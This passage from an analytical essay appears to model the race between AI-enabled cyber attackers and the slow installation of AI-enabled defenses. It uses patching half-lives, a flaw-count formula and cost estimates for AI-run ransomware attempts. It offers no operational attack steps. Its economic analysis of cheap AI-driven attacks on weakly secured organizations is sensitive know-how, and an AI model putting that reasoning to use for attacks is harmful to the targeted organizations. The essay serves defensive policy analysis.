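| New vaccine or biological sensor | Covid-19 vaccines, BioWatch | 326 days from sequence to authorization, 80 days to install sensors that remained unproven | Vaccine still in trials, sensors perhaps installed but untested |

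Companies can make an AI tool spread faster by putting it inside a product that customers already use. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI now lets CrowdStrike, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and others build its models into their security products. A customer who already has the product may need only an update, not a new contract. Government can also adopt a tool quickly if the contract and approval are simple, as they were when the US health department adopted ChatGPT.

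Some machines will go without AI defenses even when their owners buy them. Routers and other network devices often have little storage and operating systems that can't run ordinary security software. Kutscher describes spies hiding in such devices for nearly 400 days, while many organizations keep activity logs for only 90. An AI monitor on office computers wouldn't detect intruders inside these devices directly, though it might detect their activity elsewhere on the network.

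The biological row also needs a different timescale, because the six-month figure measures hacking ability and AISI says its results can't support conclusions about other abilities. AI may shorten vaccine design, but trials and production would still take most of the time needed to deliver a vaccine.

### Whether AI favors attack or defense

In a 2022 report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson modelled the race to find, exploit and patch vulnerabilities. They concluded that automatic exploit-writing helps attackers more than automatic patch-writing helps defenders. Installing patches faster could have a bigger effect than either.

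Other work suggests that defenders win if both sides search hard enough for software flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarizes a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. When both sides invest little, extra effort mostly helps attackers, who need only one flaw that the defenders missed. With enough investment, defenders can find nearly all the flaws, because a program has a limited number of them.

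A simple calculation shows how deployment lag affects this argument. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share x of them. If every fix reaches every system immediately, attackers are left with 100x(1 − x) usable flaws. If a share S of systems lacks each fix when the attackers arrive, the average system has

100x(1 − x(1 − S))

flaws that attackers can use. The last two columns take the 14% and 86% from the head-start calculation as values of S.

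| Share of flaws each side finds | All systems have the fixes | 14% lack them | 86% lack them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 29 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 20 | 79 |

Better searching for flaws eventually helps defenders if fixes are installed quickly, as Garfinkel and Dafoe argued, but only makes things worse if they are installed slowly. The dividing line is S = 50%. If at least half of systems lack the fixes when attackers arrive, getting even better at finding flaws never helps the average system. The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because two sides using similar models would tend to find the same flaws, so defenders would fix more of the ones that attackers know about. But it still supports Lohn and Jackson's emphasis on installation.

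#### Organizations with weak security

Murphy and Stone argue that people debating attack and defense usually assume that defenders respond to danger, but many defenders don't. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Companies without such protections tend to spend more on security only after an attack. They have often got away with waiting because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets.

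AI could remove that protection. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 1% chance of earning a $20,000 ransom. The expected return of $200 wouldn't pay a skilled criminal for a week's work, but it would cover a $50 run by an AI model. In one of AISI's earlier simulations, a full run cost an estimated $46 with an open-weight model and as little as $1.19 with a weaker one. The criminal would still have to negotiate, collect the money and avoid arrest, so the total cost of an attack wouldn't fall nearly as far.

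In Mandiant's 2023 data, 72% of flaws with a published exploit or demonstration had no known attacks, according to Help Net Security, which suggests that attackers left many opportunities unused. Many of those exploits were probably too unreliable, or the targets not worth attacking. But if a shortage of skilled attackers explains a good part of the 72%, cheap AI labor will bring attacks on neglected systems that have so far escaped harm. Those systems would then be in more danger than their past record of break-ins implies.

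#### The speed of institutions

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads only as fast as people and organizations change how they work. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. The AI-enabled defenses listed as slow in the table fit this argument well.

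The argument should apply to attackers too, since criminal groups also have habits and limited staff, and Mandiant's account of 2025 suggests that they were slow to benefit from AI. But attackers can take risks that defenders can't, because a criminal whose attack fails usually loses one target among thousands, while a failed update can close a hospital. I would be surprised if attackers took as long as hospitals to adopt new technology, though nobody has measured it.

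#### Early access and safer code

Mozilla is the most optimistic about AI-enabled defenses. After AI helped it fix hundreds of Firefox flaws, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* declared that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." Anthropic is also optimistic and expects developers to catch more bugs before releasing their code. This avoids deployment lag because nobody has to install a fix for a flaw that never shipped, but it doesn't help old code until someone replaces it with safer code.

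Early access gives extra time only to the defenders who get it. OpenAI's program for defenders has two tiers. In tests, the upper tier's model answered 95% of requests for advanced security work and the lower tier's version answered 2%, according to Axios. A few months are enough for a company like Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws, so *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) went too far in June when it argued that open models had already made it pointless to debate restricting the best closed ones. The argument is nearly right for an organization that needs two years to adopt a tool.

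### Objections to the forecast

#### Famous failures are over-represented

People write more about cases like WannaCry and the Admiralty than about defenses that were adopted on time, so a collection of cases will make institutions look slower than they are. This bias is a good reason not to take a half-life from the nuclear or aviation cases, which are few and unusual. It matters less for software, where the evidence includes scans and patching records from a large share of the internet. Even a fairly large error in the half-life would not change the forecast much. If the true half-life were one year instead of two, 74% of systems would still be unprotected on day 180, compared with 86% in the forecast.

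#### A few central systems matter most

Counting every system equally can exaggerate the danger. Suppose large providers hold 80% of people's data and install a defense within days, while the other 20% sits on systems with a two-year half-life and a 9% tail. Only about 17% of the data would still be unprotected on day 180. Internet routing already works somewhat like this, since large networks that filter bad routes also protect their customers.

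This is probably the best objection for ordinary users of email and web services. But attackers look for weak systems, and some weak systems are central too, as Change Healthcare's were. Murphy and Stone add that customers of the big technology companies often run enough of their own software to need separate protection.

#### Emergencies speed adoption

Heartbleed and Covid-19 both led to unusually fast responses, and a wave of AI attacks might create the same urgency. But if the emergency begins only when attackers get the model, the defenders' head start will already be over. Suppose adoption has a half-life of two years until attackers get the model on day 180, and the half-life then falls to 43 days. If 9% never adopt, the unprotected share would take about four more months to fall from 86% to 20%, with attacks under way throughout.

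The rush could start earlier if people believe a warning. Uren reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organizations to prepare for faster AI-assisted attacks. Many organizations didn't act on the NHS alerts issued before WannaCry, which is a discouraging precedent.

#### AI may change the rate itself

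Past adoption rates reflect work that people had to do, and AI may soon do much of it. A tenfold speedup would cut a two-year half-life to 73 days and leave about 25% of systems unprotected on day 180, including the tail. Rates can also jump for reasons that no curve predicts, as they did when China's address registry published RPKI records for the country's big providers.

This objection could eventually overturn the forecast, but so far AI has mostly sped up finding flaws and writing fixes, not installing them. Attackers also benefit from AI, so defenders need to speed up just to keep the same margin.

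If AI is speeding up installation, scanner data should show it fairly early. Among known exploited flaws listed since mid-2026, the share still open 28 days after listing should fall below Qualys's figure of 35%. The share still open after a year can't be measured until at least mid-2027, and by then attackers may be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.
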